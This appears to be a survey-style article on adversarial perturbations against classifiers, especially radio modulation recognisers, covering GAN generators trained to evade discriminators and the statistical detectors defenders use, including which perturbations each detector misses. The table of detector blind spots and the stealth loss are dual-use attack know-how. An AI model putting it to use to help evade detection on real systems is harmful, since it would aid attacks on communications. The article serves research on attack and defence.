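# Adversarial perturbations trained with a discriminator to evade detection

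## Adversarial perturbations, generator networks and detectors

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, computed to make a trained model give a wrong output. The model is usually a classifier, which assigns each input one label from a fixed list, for example to identify the animal in a photograph or the type of a radio transmission. Defenders look for traces of these changes, which attackers try to reduce. One way to reduce them is to train two neural networks against each other. The generator outputs perturbations, and the discriminator learns to tell the generator's output from clean signals or natural noise. Training penalises the generator whenever the discriminator succeeds. Researchers have tried this on images, radio signals and network traffic.

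The weakness came to light when Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues reported in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) that they could make image classifiers err on every image they tried, with changes that a person could hardly see. For comparison, they added random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to handwritten digits whose pixel values run from 0 to 1. The digits became almost unreadable, but the classifier still got about half of them right. Computed perturbations with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced the accuracy to zero. The direction of a perturbation therefore matters much more than its strength. The problem persists, as the title of *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) indicates.

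### One input at a time, or a generator trained once

Write $f$ for the target classifier (the model the attacker wants to mislead), $x$ for an input and $\delta$ for the perturbation. The usual definition, which Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, give for images, picks out the smallest $\delta$ that changes the label:

$$\min_{\delta}\ \|\delta\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+\delta)\neq f(x)$$

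Here $\|\delta\|_2$ is the ordinary length of $\delta$, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. If the boundary between two labels were flat, the shortest way across it would be the perpendicular, which can be computed exactly. A deep network's boundaries are curved, so DeepFool approximates the boundary as flat near the current point, steps to that approximate boundary, and repeats until the label changes. On GoogLeNet, an image classifier of the time, the resulting perturbations averaged about 0.2% of the length of the image, and each took 800 milliseconds to compute.

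That computation has to be repeated for every new input. The alternative is to train a generator once, after which it can turn each input into a perturbation in a single pass. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks*, built such a system, AdvGAN, and reported that it produced 1,000 perturbed images in under 0.01 seconds, whereas optimising each one separately took more than three hours. The comparison leaves out the time needed to train the generator, and a cruder method that takes one step along the classifier's gradient took only 0.06 seconds, so speed alone is not a decisive reason to use a generator. A generator also lets the attacker work without access to the classifier once training is over, and it provides an endless supply of perturbations for a discriminator to learn from.

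AdvGAN's generator has to see an image before it can perturb it, whereas an attacker can compute a universal perturbation without knowing which input it will be added to. *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations* (2021) describes universality as an additional constraint on $\delta$, that it must not depend on $x$. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) computed one fixed pattern per network from 10,000 images and added it to 50,000 others. The label changed on 82% to 90% of them, depending on the network. These patterns had about 4% of the length of an average image, which for GoogLeNet is roughly twenty times what DeepFool needed when it tailored the change to each image.

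*Learning Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Generative Models* (2017) then combined the two ideas. Its generator takes random numbers instead of an image, so each draw produces a different perturbation meant to work on any input.

### Signals that the attacker cannot see in advance

Universal perturbations are convenient for attacks on photographs but close to necessary for attacks on radio. The radio attacker is a third party with its own transmitter, and the perturbation combines with the legitimate signal in the air, on its way to the receiver. Bahramali, Nasr and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Adversarial Attacks Against DNN-Based Wireless Communication Systems*, start from the difficulty that the attacker has to commit to a perturbation before knowing what the legitimate transmitter will send.

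Live network traffic poses the same problem. Encryption hides the contents of packets but leaves their sizes and timings largely unchanged, and classifiers can use these patterns to infer which website someone is visiting. In *Blind Adversarial Network Perturbations*, Nasr, Bahramali and Houmansadr (2020) consider an attacker, meaning anyone who wants the classifier to fail, who delays, pads or inserts packets as they pass, without buffering the traffic or knowing which packets come next. In their main example, the attacker is a benign relay in the anonymity network Tor that protects its users from surveillance.

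*The Best Defense Is a Good Offense* (2019) is one exception. The transmitter perturbs its own signal to keep an eavesdropper from classifying it, so it has access to the signal before sending it.

A radio receiver can estimate and remove a single universal perturbation, because communication systems regularly send pilot signals whose content the receiver already knows. The receiver subtracts the known pilot from the received signal, takes the remainder as an estimate of the perturbation, and subtracts that estimate from later signals. Bahramali and colleagues therefore chose a generator fed with random numbers, so that the attacker can send a different perturbation every time.

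### Radio samples, channel noise and decibels

A digital receiver measures the incoming wave at regular intervals and stores two numbers each time. The in-phase value is the part of the wave in step with a reference oscillation, and the quadrature value is the part a quarter of a cycle out of step. Together they give the wave's strength and phase at that moment. Much of the research uses the public dataset RML2016.10a, in which each example has 128 in-phase and 128 quadrature values, so a classifier receives 256 numbers where an image classifier would receive pixels.

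The usual task is modulation recognition, in which a classifier uses samples of a radio signal to identify the scheme that encodes information in it. QPSK, for instance, uses four phases, and 16-QAM uses sixteen combinations of phase and strength. The dataset has 220,000 examples of eleven such schemes. *Adversarial Machine Learning in Wireless Communications using RF Data* (Adesina, Hsieh and colleagues, 2020) illustrates a successful attack with a QPSK signal that the classifier misclassifies as 16-QAM.

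A receiver gets the transmitted signal plus noise from the channel, which the standard model treats as additive white Gaussian noise: an independent, normally distributed value added to every sample. If $x$ is the signal, $n$ the noise and $\delta$ the adversarial perturbation, the receiver sees $x+n$ normally and $x+\delta+n$ under attack. A defender therefore expects some disturbance in every signal and, to detect an attack, has to decide whether the disturbance is of the expected kind. The model also makes attacks look easier than they are. In *Channel-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Wireless Signal Classifiers*, Kim, Sagduyu and colleagues (2020) point out that real channels weaken the perturbation and shift its phase, and they found that attacks designed without accounting for this failed to fool the classifier.

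Engineers state the strength of a radio perturbation as a perturbation-to-signal ratio (PSR), the received power of the perturbation divided by the received power of the signal. They give it in decibels, ten times the base-10 logarithm of the ratio. At 0 dB the two have equal power. At −10 dB the perturbation has a tenth of the signal's power, and at −20 dB it has a hundredth. Power is proportional to the square of amplitude, so at −20 dB the perturbation has a tenth of the signal's amplitude.

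Noise is measured on a similar scale, the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR). Bahramali and colleagues attacked modulation recognition at an SNR of 10 dB, where the noise has a tenth of the signal's power. A perturbation at −10 dB is then as strong as the noise, and one at −20 dB has a tenth of the noise's power. Images leave much less room for perturbations. The universal image patterns with 4% of an image's length are at about −28 dB on the perturbation scale, and photographs normally have no visible noise to hide them.

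### The contest between two networks

The method for training a generator and a discriminator together comes from the generative adversarial network (GAN), which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014 as a way to produce realistic images. The two networks train in alternation. The discriminator learns to tell the generator's samples from real ones, and the generator learns to produce samples that are harder to tell apart. If training succeeds, the samples become so realistic that the discriminator can do little better than guess. An attacker using this method also trains the generator to make the target classifier err, and a number called the stealth weight (alpha) sets how much evading the discriminator counts relative to causing errors. The attacker must also choose what serves as the real data. Xiao and colleagues had their discriminator compare whole perturbed images with clean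 ones, while Bahramali and colleagues had theirs compare the perturbation alone with Gaussian noise.

### Detectors and the base rate

The attacker trains the discriminator. A detector is any test the defender runs to decide whether an input has been perturbed, and it may have nothing in common with the discriminator. A detector can miss perturbed inputs or flag clean ones, so measuring its performance takes two numbers. The true positive rate is the share of perturbed inputs it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of clean inputs it flags.

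A detector can have a high true positive rate and a low false positive rate and still be close to useless when perturbed inputs are rare. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) explains why with a medical test, and the same reasoning applies to perturbations. Suppose an attacker has perturbed 1 input in 10,000, and a detector has a true positive rate of 99% and a false positive rate of 1%. Out of a million inputs, 100 are perturbed, and the detector flags 99 of them. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 clean inputs, producing 9,999 false alarms, so only about 1% of its alarms are correct.

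Axelsson then applied the arithmetic to a small computer network that produces a million log records a day, 20 of which come from intrusions. Even if a detector catches every intrusion, its false positive rate must be as low as 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At 1 in 1,000, only about 2% are real, and Axelsson remarks that nobody will bother to react to them. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) found that false alarm rates were only nominally better two decades later. In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020) show that the standard plot of detection rate against false positive rate can look excellent even when too few alarms are correct for the detector to be practical. In their example, the common class outnumbers the rare one by only 100 to 1.

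How rare attacks are depends on the setting. A jammer that transmits all day perturbs every signal on the channel, and a defender who suspects a jammer can pool thousands of signals before deciding whether one is present. The example applies most strongly when the defender must judge each input separately and nearly all inputs are benign.

### Who knows what

Papers on attacks usually begin by stating what the attacker knows about the classifier. A white-box attacker knows everything about it, including its architecture and weights. The meaning of "black-box" varies. In *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019) use it for an attacker who can observe the model's outputs, whereas Bahramali and colleagues use it for one with little or no knowledge of the model. The difference matters in radio because, as Adesina and colleagues note, a wireless attacker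 cannot query the receiver's classifier and see its outputs.

An attacker in this position can train a substitute classifier and compute perturbations against it, which often work on the real one too, at least in part. The universal pattern that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed for one image network, VGG-19, changed more than half of the labels on each of the five other networks they tried, though the rate for some other pairings was below 40%. AdvGAN falls in between because it needs the classifier during training but not afterwards, a setting Xiao and colleagues call "semi-whitebox".

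An attacker can have all of the classifier's weights without knowing that a detector is running, or know the detector well and have to guess at the classifier. Nasr and colleagues specify what their attacker knows about the inputs, the model and the training data, and Kim and colleagues vary what theirs knows about the channel, the input and the classifier. Neither group specifies what the attacker knows about the detector. Bahramali and colleagues instead vary how much the defender knows about the generator. An adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and designs the attack against it, may not need a discriminator, because the attacker can train against the real detector if a working copy is available. Attackers without a copy can use a discriminator to approximate what the unknown detector might notice.

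### Small, imperceptible and undetectable

Attack papers tend to conflate three goals. A perturbation is small if a measure of its size, such as its length or power, stays under a limit. It is imperceptible if people do not notice it. It is statistically undetectable if no test can distinguish perturbed inputs from clean ones better than chance.

Some papers treat a perturbation's low power as making it hard to detect. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues call universal perturbations "relatively difficult to detect" because they are very small, and Kim and colleagues cap the perturbation's power to make the attack "stealthy (i.e., hard to detect)". Limiting power surely helps, but it is not enough to make a perturbation invisible to people or statistically indistinguishable from noise. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) observes that people can often just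 about see a 4% distortion, which is why universal image patterns are called "quasi-imperceptible". Bahramali and colleagues start from the premise that a perturbation is a deliberately optimised vector, and is therefore easy to tell from noise unless the attacker takes steps to disguise it. A perturbation shaped like Gaussian noise can have exactly the same power as one with a pattern that a simple network detects nearly every time.

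In radio, perturbations mostly don't need to look natural to people, because nobody looks at the samples. They still need to keep the received signal consistent with the noise expected from the channel. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Wireless Signal Classifiers using CDI-aware GANs* (2023) also aims for this, and trains a generator to match its perturbations to the expected Gaussian profile.

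In these papers, "undetectable" nearly always means undetectable by a particular test, often the discriminator that the generator trained against. A perturbation that passes that test may still fail another test that examines the signal differently or examines more signals at once.

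## What detectors measure in a perturbed signal

A detector computes a number, called a test statistic, from an input or a batch of inputs and raises an alarm when that number crosses a threshold. The defender usually sets the threshold on clean inputs, based on how many false alarms are tolerable. Which perturbations a detector can catch depends mostly on which statistic it computes. The statistic discards nearly everything about the input, and a perturbation that changes only the discarded information can't be detected at any threshold.

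### Peaks, averages and the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test

The peak-to-average power ratio (PAPR) of a signal is its highest momentary power divided by its mean power. If $s_1,\dots,s_T$ are the samples, each combining an in-phase and a quadrature value in one complex number, then

$$\mathrm{PAPR}(s)=\frac{\max_t |s_t|^2}{\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}|s_t|^2}$$

Kokalj-Filipovic and Miller (2019), in *Adversarial Examples in RF Deep Learning*, proposed using the peak-to-average power ratio to detect adversarial perturbations. They had noticed that a perturbation barely changed the plotted in-phase and quadrature values but changed the signal's amplitude more visibly. Amplitude alone is a poor statistic because a signal weakens with distance. Dividing the peak power by the mean power cancels any factor that the channel applies equally to all samples.

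Their signals came from a public dataset by the company DeepSig and used four modulation schemes: BPSK (two phases), QPSK (four), 8-PSK (eight) and 16-QAM. Each signal had 1,024 samples, covering roughly 100 symbols. A symbol is one setting of phase and strength that carries a few bits. They perturbed the signals with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which changes every value by the same small amount $\varepsilon$, up or down according to the sign of the classifier's gradient. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, the classifier's accuracy fell from 99.9% to 48%.

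The PAPR of one signal depends on the data it happens to carry, so a single value proves little. Kokalj-Filipovic and Miller compared collections of values with the two-sample Kolmogorov-Smirnov test. Let $F_1(t)$ be the share of clean signals with a PAPR of at most $t$, and $F_2(t)$ the same share for perturbed signals. The statistic is the largest gap between the two curves:

$$D=\max_t |F_1(t)-F_2(t)|$$

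The test converts $D$ into a p-value, the probability of a gap at least this large if both collections came from the same distribution. A small p-value is evidence that they did not, and a common threshold is 0.05. These are the p-values that Kokalj-Filipovic and Miller obtained when they compared clean with perturbed signals:

| Modulation | 50 signals of each kind | 200 signals of each kind |
|---|---|---|
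| BPSK | 0.00003 | 0.0000000015 |
| QPSK | 0.0004 | 0.00006 |
| 8-PSK | 0.00007 | 0.0000000002 |
| 16-QAM | 0.24 | 0.014 |

With 50 signals, the test clearly separated perturbed BPSK from clean BPSK, but it could not separate perturbed 16-QAM from clean 16-QAM. With 200 signals, it could separate both pairs.

The number of signals matters because two collections from the same distribution also differ a little by chance, and this chance gap shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of signals. At a p-value threshold of 0.05, $D$ has to exceed about $1.36\sqrt{2/n}$ for two collections of $n$ signals each, which is 0.27 for 50 signals and 0.14 for 200. The gap for 16-QAM was about 0.20 with 50 signals and 0.155 with 200, estimated from the published p-values with the usual approximation. Chance could easily explain the gap with 50 signals but not the smaller gap with 200.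 For BPSK the gaps were about 0.46 and 0.32, above the cutoff at both sizes.

Another reason 16-QAM is harder is that its symbols vary in strength, unlike those of BPSK, QPSK and 8-PSK, so its peaks and average depend more on the data. Kokalj-Filipovic and Miller suggest that a 16-QAM signal needs more than 1,024 samples before its PAPR becomes a good statistic.

The experiment provides less evidence about false alarms. As a control, Kokalj-Filipovic and Miller also compared clean signals with other clean signals. For BPSK with 50 signals, the p-value was 0.0044, so a defender with a threshold of 0.05, or even 0.01, would have raised a false alarm. When two collections come from the same distribution, the p-value is about equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, whatever their size, so Kokalj-Filipovic and Miller were wrong to expect the control values to approach one as the collections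 grew. One low value may be due to chance, and one control per modulation and sample size is far too few to estimate a false positive rate.

In operation, a receiver would have to collect dozens of signals of one modulation before comparing their PAPR values with stored values for the modulation that its classifier reports. It would investigate further if the two disagreed. PAPR does not depend on the phase or order of the samples, so a perturbation that changed only these would leave it unchanged.

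### The power spectrum

The power spectrum, which describes how a signal's power is spread over frequencies, depends on the order of the samples. Transmitters keep their signals within an assigned band, and receivers usually sample fast enough to record some frequencies outside it. In a clean recording, those outer frequencies contain only noise, and white noise has the same power at every frequency. A perturbation computed from a classifier's gradient need not follow either pattern. *Dual-Domain Constraints* (2025) plots the spectra of perturbations from five attack methods on a 16-QAM signal at a signal-to-noise ratio of 18 dB. The dataset has an oversampling rate of 2, so a good part of the recorded frequency range lies outside the signal's band.

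A defender could measure the power in a band where no signal should be, or how far the residual noise deviates from a flat spectrum, and compare the result with a threshold set from clean recordings. These measurements reveal a perturbation when its power is concentrated in a narrow range of frequencies. For example, a perturbation with a tenth of the noise's total power, all within a tenth of the frequency range, doubles the power in that range but raises the total by only 10%.

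Some defences use the same idea without flagging the input. *A JiT-Based Denoising Defense Method Against Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes an earlier radio defence that suppresses the high-frequency components of perturbations before classification. But Adesina and colleagues cite work in which the attacker tries to preserve both the signal's spectral shape and its bit error rate. A power spectrum also omits the phase relationships between frequencies, so two very different waveforms can have the same power spectrum.

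### Comparing whole batches of inputs

PAPR and spectral tests depend on someone choosing a good summary of the signal. Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017), in *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, avoided that choice and compared whole inputs, using a distance called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). For a batch $x_1,\dots,x_n$ of known clean inputs and a batch $y_1,\dots,y_m$ of suspect ones, it is

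$$\mathrm{MMD}=\sup_{f\in\mathcal F}\left(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n} f(x_i)-\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^{m} f(y_j)\right)$$

In this formula $f$ is not the classifier but any function from a set $\mathcal F$ of suitably smooth functions. The MMD is the largest difference in average value that any such function can produce between the batches. Nobody has to search through the functions one by one, because a kernel, a measure of how similar two inputs are, gives the answer directly. Grosse and colleagues used the Gaussian kernel $k(x,y)=\exp(-\|x-y\|^2/2\sigma^2)$, which is close to 1 for inputs that nearly coincide and close to 0 for inputs far apart. With it,

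$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,i'}k(x_i,x_{i'})+\frac{1}{m^2}\sum_{j,j'}k(y_j,y_{j'})-\frac{2}{nm}\sum_{i,j}k(x_i,y_j)$$

The first two terms are the average similarity within each batch, and the third subtracts the average similarity between the batches. The result is large if suspect inputs resemble each other more than they resemble clean inputs.

The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) needed to flag a batch depends on the data, so Grosse and colleagues used bootstrapping to estimate the range of values expected by chance. They drew 10,000 random resamples from the available inputs and computed the MMD for each. They flagged a batch if its p-value was below 0.05. Clean batches passed about 95% of the time, as expected at that threshold.

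They then looked for the batch size at which the test detected the attack in all 200 repetitions. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, 10 inputs were enough for an attack on a support vector machine, a classifier that separates classes with flat boundaries. Detecting FGSM took 50, though the perturbation was very strong, with $\varepsilon=0.275$ on pixels that run from 0 to 1. An attack that alters only about 20 of the 784 pixels took 100. The test failed even with 500 inputs against an attack on decision trees that changes one pixel on average. The kernel depends on the distance between whole images, and changing a single pixel barely affects that distance.

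Grosse and colleagues also measured the MMD for digits that they had altered harmlessly. Two clean sets had an MMD of 0.105. FGSM with $\varepsilon=0.07$ raised it to 0.281, but mirroring the images raised it to 0.306 and blurring them raised it to 1.021. The test detects a change in the distribution, whatever caused it, so it might well also raise an alarm when a defender's users replace their cameras.

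A batch test cannot identify which input is perturbed. Its statistic is an average over pairs, to which clean and perturbed inputs contribute in the same way, so an alarm applies only to the batch as a whole. Testing one input at a time doesn't solve the problem, because a single point gives almost no information about the distribution it came from. Grosse and colleagues tried this and several simpler outlier tests, and found that many of them failed on high-dimensional inputs.

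The reported batch sizes apply to batches in which every input is perturbed. If only a share $\lambda$ is perturbed, the underlying MMD shrinks to $\lambda$ times its full value, while chance fluctuations shrink only in inverse proportion to the square root of the batch size. The defender then needs about $1/\lambda^2$ times as many inputs. If one input in ten is perturbed, a batch of 50 must grow to about 5,000. The same scaling applies to the gap in the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test. Batch tests therefore suit a receiver facing a constant jammer, but they are of little use when perturbed inputs are rare.

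Grosse and colleagues also argue that, in general, some test must work, because if perturbed inputs followed the distribution that the classifier learned, the classifier would label them correctly. But classifiers also mislabel ordinary inputs, so an error does not prove that an input lies outside the distribution. Even if a difference exists, detecting it may take more inputs than the defender will ever collect.

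### Uncertainty in the classifier's output

A classifier normally assigns a probability to each label and reports the most likely one. The other probabilities contain information that a detector can use, and they come at no extra cost. Their entropy measures how spread out they are. With probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_C$ for $C$ labels,

$$H(x)=-\sum_{i=1}^{C}p_i(x)\log p_i(x)$$

The entropy of a classifier's output probabilities is 0 if one label has all the probability, and $\log C$, its maximum, if all $C$ labels are equally likely. When Kokalj-Filipovic and Miller plotted the outputs of a trained classifier, clean signals clustered near the corners, where one label has probability 1, and perturbed signals were scattered in between.

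Kokalj-Filipovic and Miller ran the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test again with entropy in place of PAPR, and it separated the same modulations much better. For 50 signals of 16-QAM, the p-value was about 0.000004, compared with 0.24 for PAPR. The p-value for the clean 16-QAM control was again uncomfortably low, at 0.02. But entropy depends on the classifier as well as the signal. Anything that makes the classifier less certain raises it, including a channel that the training data did not cover. They do not claim that the test would still work after transmission over the air.

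Making the classifier more resistant to attack can also weaken the test. *Mitigation of Adversarial Examples in RF Deep Classifiers Utilizing AutoEncoder Pre-training* (Kokalj-Filipovic, Miller and colleagues, 2019) describes a classifier whose first layers came from an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress its input and rebuild it. This pre-training made the classifier more resistant to FGSM, but it also made the perturbed outputs look more like clean ones. For 50 signals, the p-values for BPSK, QPSK and 8-PSK rose from practically zero with the ordinary classifier to 0.02, 0.16 and 0.5 with the pre-trained one. They stayed near zero only with the full dataset.

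*Conformal Shield* (Wen, Ke and colleagues, 2024) uses the classifier's probabilities to build a set of plausible labels for each radio signal. The method, conformal prediction, scores how badly a label fits a signal as $-\log p(y\mid x)$. The defender computes this score for the correct labels of many clean signals that the classifier did not train on, and finds the value that 90% of the scores fall below. For a new signal, the set contains every label with a score below that value. On clean signals, the set contains the correct label about 90% of the time and, if the classifier is good, usually little else, so a larger set suggests that the signal may have been perturbed.

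Wen and colleagues tested this on signals at a signal-to-noise ratio of 16 dB. The sets grew markedly with perturbation strength for two iterative attacks, but set size was an unreliable sign of FGSM attacks and weak perturbations. They therefore added a second measure, which pools the scores of many short slices from one longer transmission. This measure shifted noticeably even at a perturbation-to-signal ratio of −20 dB. They plot these shifts but do not report detection and false positive rates, so the method is hard to compare with others. They attacked only modulations that the classifier recognised well before the attack.

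Both methods assume that a perturbed input leaves the classifier unsure. That is plausible for an attack that stops just past the boundary between two labels, but an attacker can push the input further past it. A widely used attack by Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner has a setting for how far the wrong label's score must exceed all others. A perturbation that makes the classifier confidently wrong leaves the entropy low and the label set small.

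### How scores move when the defender adds noise

A classifier's error can be fragile even when the classifier is confident. In *The Odds are Odd*, Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019) add random noise to an image and measure how the class scores change. They find that the scores of an adversarially perturbed image drift back towards its true class, whereas the scores of a clean image show no preferred direction. An attacker typically searches for a perturbation that works for one exact image, so random changes to the image weaken its effect a little.

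Write $h_z(x)$ for the classifier's score for class $z$ before it converts scores into probabilities, and let $y$ be the class it reports. For every other class $z$, the detector measures how much $z$ gains on $y$ when noise $\eta$ is added, averaged over many draws of noise:

$$g_{y,z}(x)=\mathbb{E}_\eta\big[(h_z-h_y)(x+\eta)\big]-(h_z-h_y)(x)$$

Some classes are easily confused, so noise shifts their scores even on clean images. Roth and colleagues correct for this by subtracting the average shift for each pair of classes and dividing by the standard deviation, both measured on clean training images. They then set a threshold for each pair that keeps the false positive rate around 1%. Neither step requires adversarial examples. The test flags an image if the corrected shift for any class $z$ exceeds its threshold.

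Adding noise to a perturbed signal usually raises the true class's score the most, so the detector can also suggest the correct label. The classifier's new answer is usually still wrong, because the true class's score rarely overtakes the wrong one's.

On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the test detected 99.6% to 99.9% of perturbed images across five networks, with false positive rates of 0.3% to 1.9%. The images were perturbed with projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small steps along the gradient and keeps the total change to each pixel within a limit, here 2 of 255 brightness levels. On the smaller images of CIFAR-10, detection ranged from 94% to 99%. Against the Carlini-Wagner attack, it was 92%, with 4.8% false positives. Weaker perturbations were harder to detect but also fooled the classifier less often.

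These results are strong for a test that judges one image at a time, but they come from attacks that weren't designed to evade it. Attackers who planned for the noise did better. Where perturbed inputs are rare, most alarms would be false even with a false positive rate of 1%.

This test may work less well on radio signals than on photographs. It relies on perturbations failing when noise is added, but the channel has already added noise to everything a receiver measures. A radio perturbation that still fools the classifier after transmission tolerates some noise, so adding more may reveal less. The receiver would also have to run its classifier many times on each signal.

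### Networks trained to detect

A defender can train a network on clean and perturbed examples to find a distinguishing statistic, rather than choosing one in advance. Grosse and colleagues did this to address the main weakness of their batch test. They added a class for perturbed inputs to the classifier and retrained it on batches of two thirds clean and one third perturbed examples. On MNIST, the retrained classifier assigned at least 99.8% of FGSM inputs with $\varepsilon$ of 0.2 or more to the new class, and 84% of inputs from the attack that alters selected pixels. Accuracy on clean digits fell from 99.2% to between 98.0% and 98.8%. They acknowledge in a note that optimisation-based attacks later broke the method.

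*Countermeasures Against Adversarial Examples in Radio Signal Classification* (2024), first published in a journal in 2021, proposed neural rejection. A support vector machine takes as input the features from the classifier's last layer and rejects signals whose features do not fit any class. Rejection is useful even without a corrected label, because the operator learns that someone is interfering and that the classification is unreliable.

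*Vision Transformer with Adversarial Indicator Token against Adversarial Attacks* (Zhang, Lambotharan and colleagues, 2025) combines the classifier and the detector in one network. A transformer cuts the signal into short patches, represents each as a list of numbers, and repeatedly updates each list with a weighted mixture of the others. Designers usually add one extra list, called a token, that collects information from all the patches and is used to predict the label. Zhang and colleagues added a second token that is used to predict whether the signal is perturbed. They generated PGD perturbations throughout training and weighted detection errors nine times as heavily as modulation recognition errors.

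They tested it on 1,000 clean and 1,000 perturbed signals from RML2016.10a, at a signal-to-noise ratio of 10 dB. Their attacker had full access to the network and targeted both outputs. Each step followed the gradients for the label and for the detector, and the iterative attack stopped only when the label was wrong and the detector reported a clean signal. Detection rates were as follows:

| Attack | Perturbation at −20 dB relative to the signal | Perturbation at −10 dB |
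|---|---|---|
| One gradient step | 85% | 89% |
| PGD (many steps) | 80% | 68% |

More power made the one-step attack easier to detect and the iterative attack harder to detect, probably because an attacker who takes many steps can use the extra power to mislead the detector, while a single step is too crude for that.

Zhang and colleagues also compared their network with four alternatives. Against PGD at −10 dB, nearly every perturbed signal got past all four, while 32% got past theirs. But of the four, only neural rejection has a detector. The other three are classifiers, two of them trained for robustness, and can succeed only by labeling the signal correctly. Zhang and colleagues measure accuracy over clean and perturbed signals together and give no separate false positive rate, so readers can't calculate what fraction of alarms would be correct on a channel where attacks are rare.

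Like the attacker's discriminator, a trained detector responds to whatever features separated clean from perturbed examples during training. A new kind of attack may not produce those features. Unlike PAPR, the detector has no fixed blind spot that can be derived from a formula.

### Reconstruction error

A defender who has no perturbed examples can model clean signals alone. The usual tool is an autoencoder trained only on clean data. Because it has to pass the input through a narrow middle layer, it learns to rebuild the kinds of signal it has seen and rebuilds others badly. If $\hat{x}$ is the rebuilt version of an input $x$ with $N$ values, the statistic is the mean squared error

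$$e(x)=\frac1N\|x-\hat{x}\|^2$$

and the detector flags inputs with an error above a threshold. *Physical Layer-Based Device Fingerprinting for Wireless Security* (2025) describes this method for recognising unauthorised transmitters, whose hardware leaves slightly different marks on the signal from those of the devices used in training.

Adversarial perturbations are harder to detect than rogue devices. An ideal autoencoder would rebuild the transmitted signal without the channel noise or the perturbation, so its error would be roughly their combined power. At a signal-to-noise ratio of 10 dB, a perturbation 20 dB below the signal adds only 10% to that error, and the test mostly measures excess power. A less ideal autoencoder may also rebuild part of the perturbation, which reduces the error further. In either case, the mean squared error measures how much the input differs from its rebuilt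 version but not the direction of the difference, and an adversarial perturbation's effectiveness depends on its direction.

Recent radio research uses reconstruction more to repair signals than to detect attacks. *A JiT-Based Denoising Defense Method Against Adversarial Examples* treats perturbed signals as noisy ones that have moved off the manifold of clean signals, the comparatively thin region of all possible sample values that real signals occupy. A denoiser moves them back before classification. The paper also describes a related defence that repairs perturbed signals with a masked autoencoder. Zhang and colleagues mention an older filter that trains a separate generative adversarial network for every modulation scheme, which they consider too demanding for small devices. A defender could turn any of these into a detector by measuring how far the repair moves the signal, but with repair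 alone the receiver needs no threshold and still gets a label.

The table lists what each kind of detector responds to and which changes leave its statistic more or less where it was.

| Detector | What it needs | Responds to | Largely unaffected by |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAPR with the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test | Dozens to hundreds of signals of one modulation | Changes in peak power relative to the mean | Changes in phase or in the order of samples |
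| Power spectrum | One signal, or an average over many | Power at unexpected frequencies | Perturbations with the expected spectrum |
| MMD | A batch, with a large share of it perturbed | Any shift in the distribution, including harmless ones | Changes to very few values; rare perturbed inputs |
| Output entropy and label sets | The classifier's probabilities, usually for several inputs | Unusual uncertainty | Confident errors |
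| Response to added noise | Class scores from many noisy copies of one input | Perturbations that noise partly undoes | Perturbations that tolerate noise |
| Trained detector | One input, plus perturbed examples for training | Features that marked the attacks used in training | Attacks without those features |
| Reconstruction error | One input, plus clean examples for training | Structure that clean signals lack | Perturbations much weaker than the noise |

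## How the discriminator loss works

Training reduces a single number, so an attacker who wants perturbations that cause errors, stay weak and avoid detection has to combine all three goals in one objective.

### Three terms in one objective

The attacker trains a generator $G$, which outputs a perturbation $\delta$, and a discriminator $D$, which takes a sample $u$ and returns a number between 0 and 1. That number, $D(u)$, estimates the probability that the sample is natural, meaning a clean signal in some attacks and ordinary channel noise in others. The generator's objective is

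$$J(G)=L_{\text{err}}+\alpha L_{\text{disc}}+\beta L_{\text{size}}$$

and training adjusts the generator's weights to make it as small as possible. Xiao and colleagues wrote AdvGAN's objective in this form.

The error term $L_{\text{err}}$ is low when the target classifier is wrong. The simplest choice is the classifier's own training loss with the sign reversed. That choice has no floor, so the generator can keep lowering it by making an already wrong classifier more confident. Xiao and colleagues used a version that stops. They picked a wrong label $t$ in advance and, with $s_i$ for the classifier's score for label $i$, minimised

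$$L_{\text{err}}=\mathbb{E}\,\max\Big(\max_{i\neq t}s_i(x+\delta)-s_t(x+\delta),\;0\Big)$$

This term is positive while any other label scores higher than $t$ and zero once $t$ has the highest score. From then on, only the other two terms affect that image.

The size term limits the perturbation's strength. AdvGAN uses $L_{\text{size}}=\mathbb{E}\max(0,\|\delta\|_2-c)$, which is zero for perturbations up to length $c$ and then grows with the excess. This limit is soft, because the generator can exceed it when doing so lowers the rest of the loss by more than it raises the size term. Bahramali and colleagues set a hard limit instead. Whenever $\|\delta\|_2^2$ exceeds the permitted power $P$, they multiply the perturbation by $\sqrt{P}/\|\delta\|_2$, so the objective needs no size term.

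The discriminator loss is

$$L_{\text{disc}}=\mathbb{E}\log\big(1-D(u)\big)$$

where $u$ is a sample that contains the generator's output. It is 0 when the discriminator is certain that the sample is perturbed, −0.69 when it is undecided, and −2.3 when it gives the sample a 90% chance of being natural. The generator therefore lowers its objective by fooling the discriminator.

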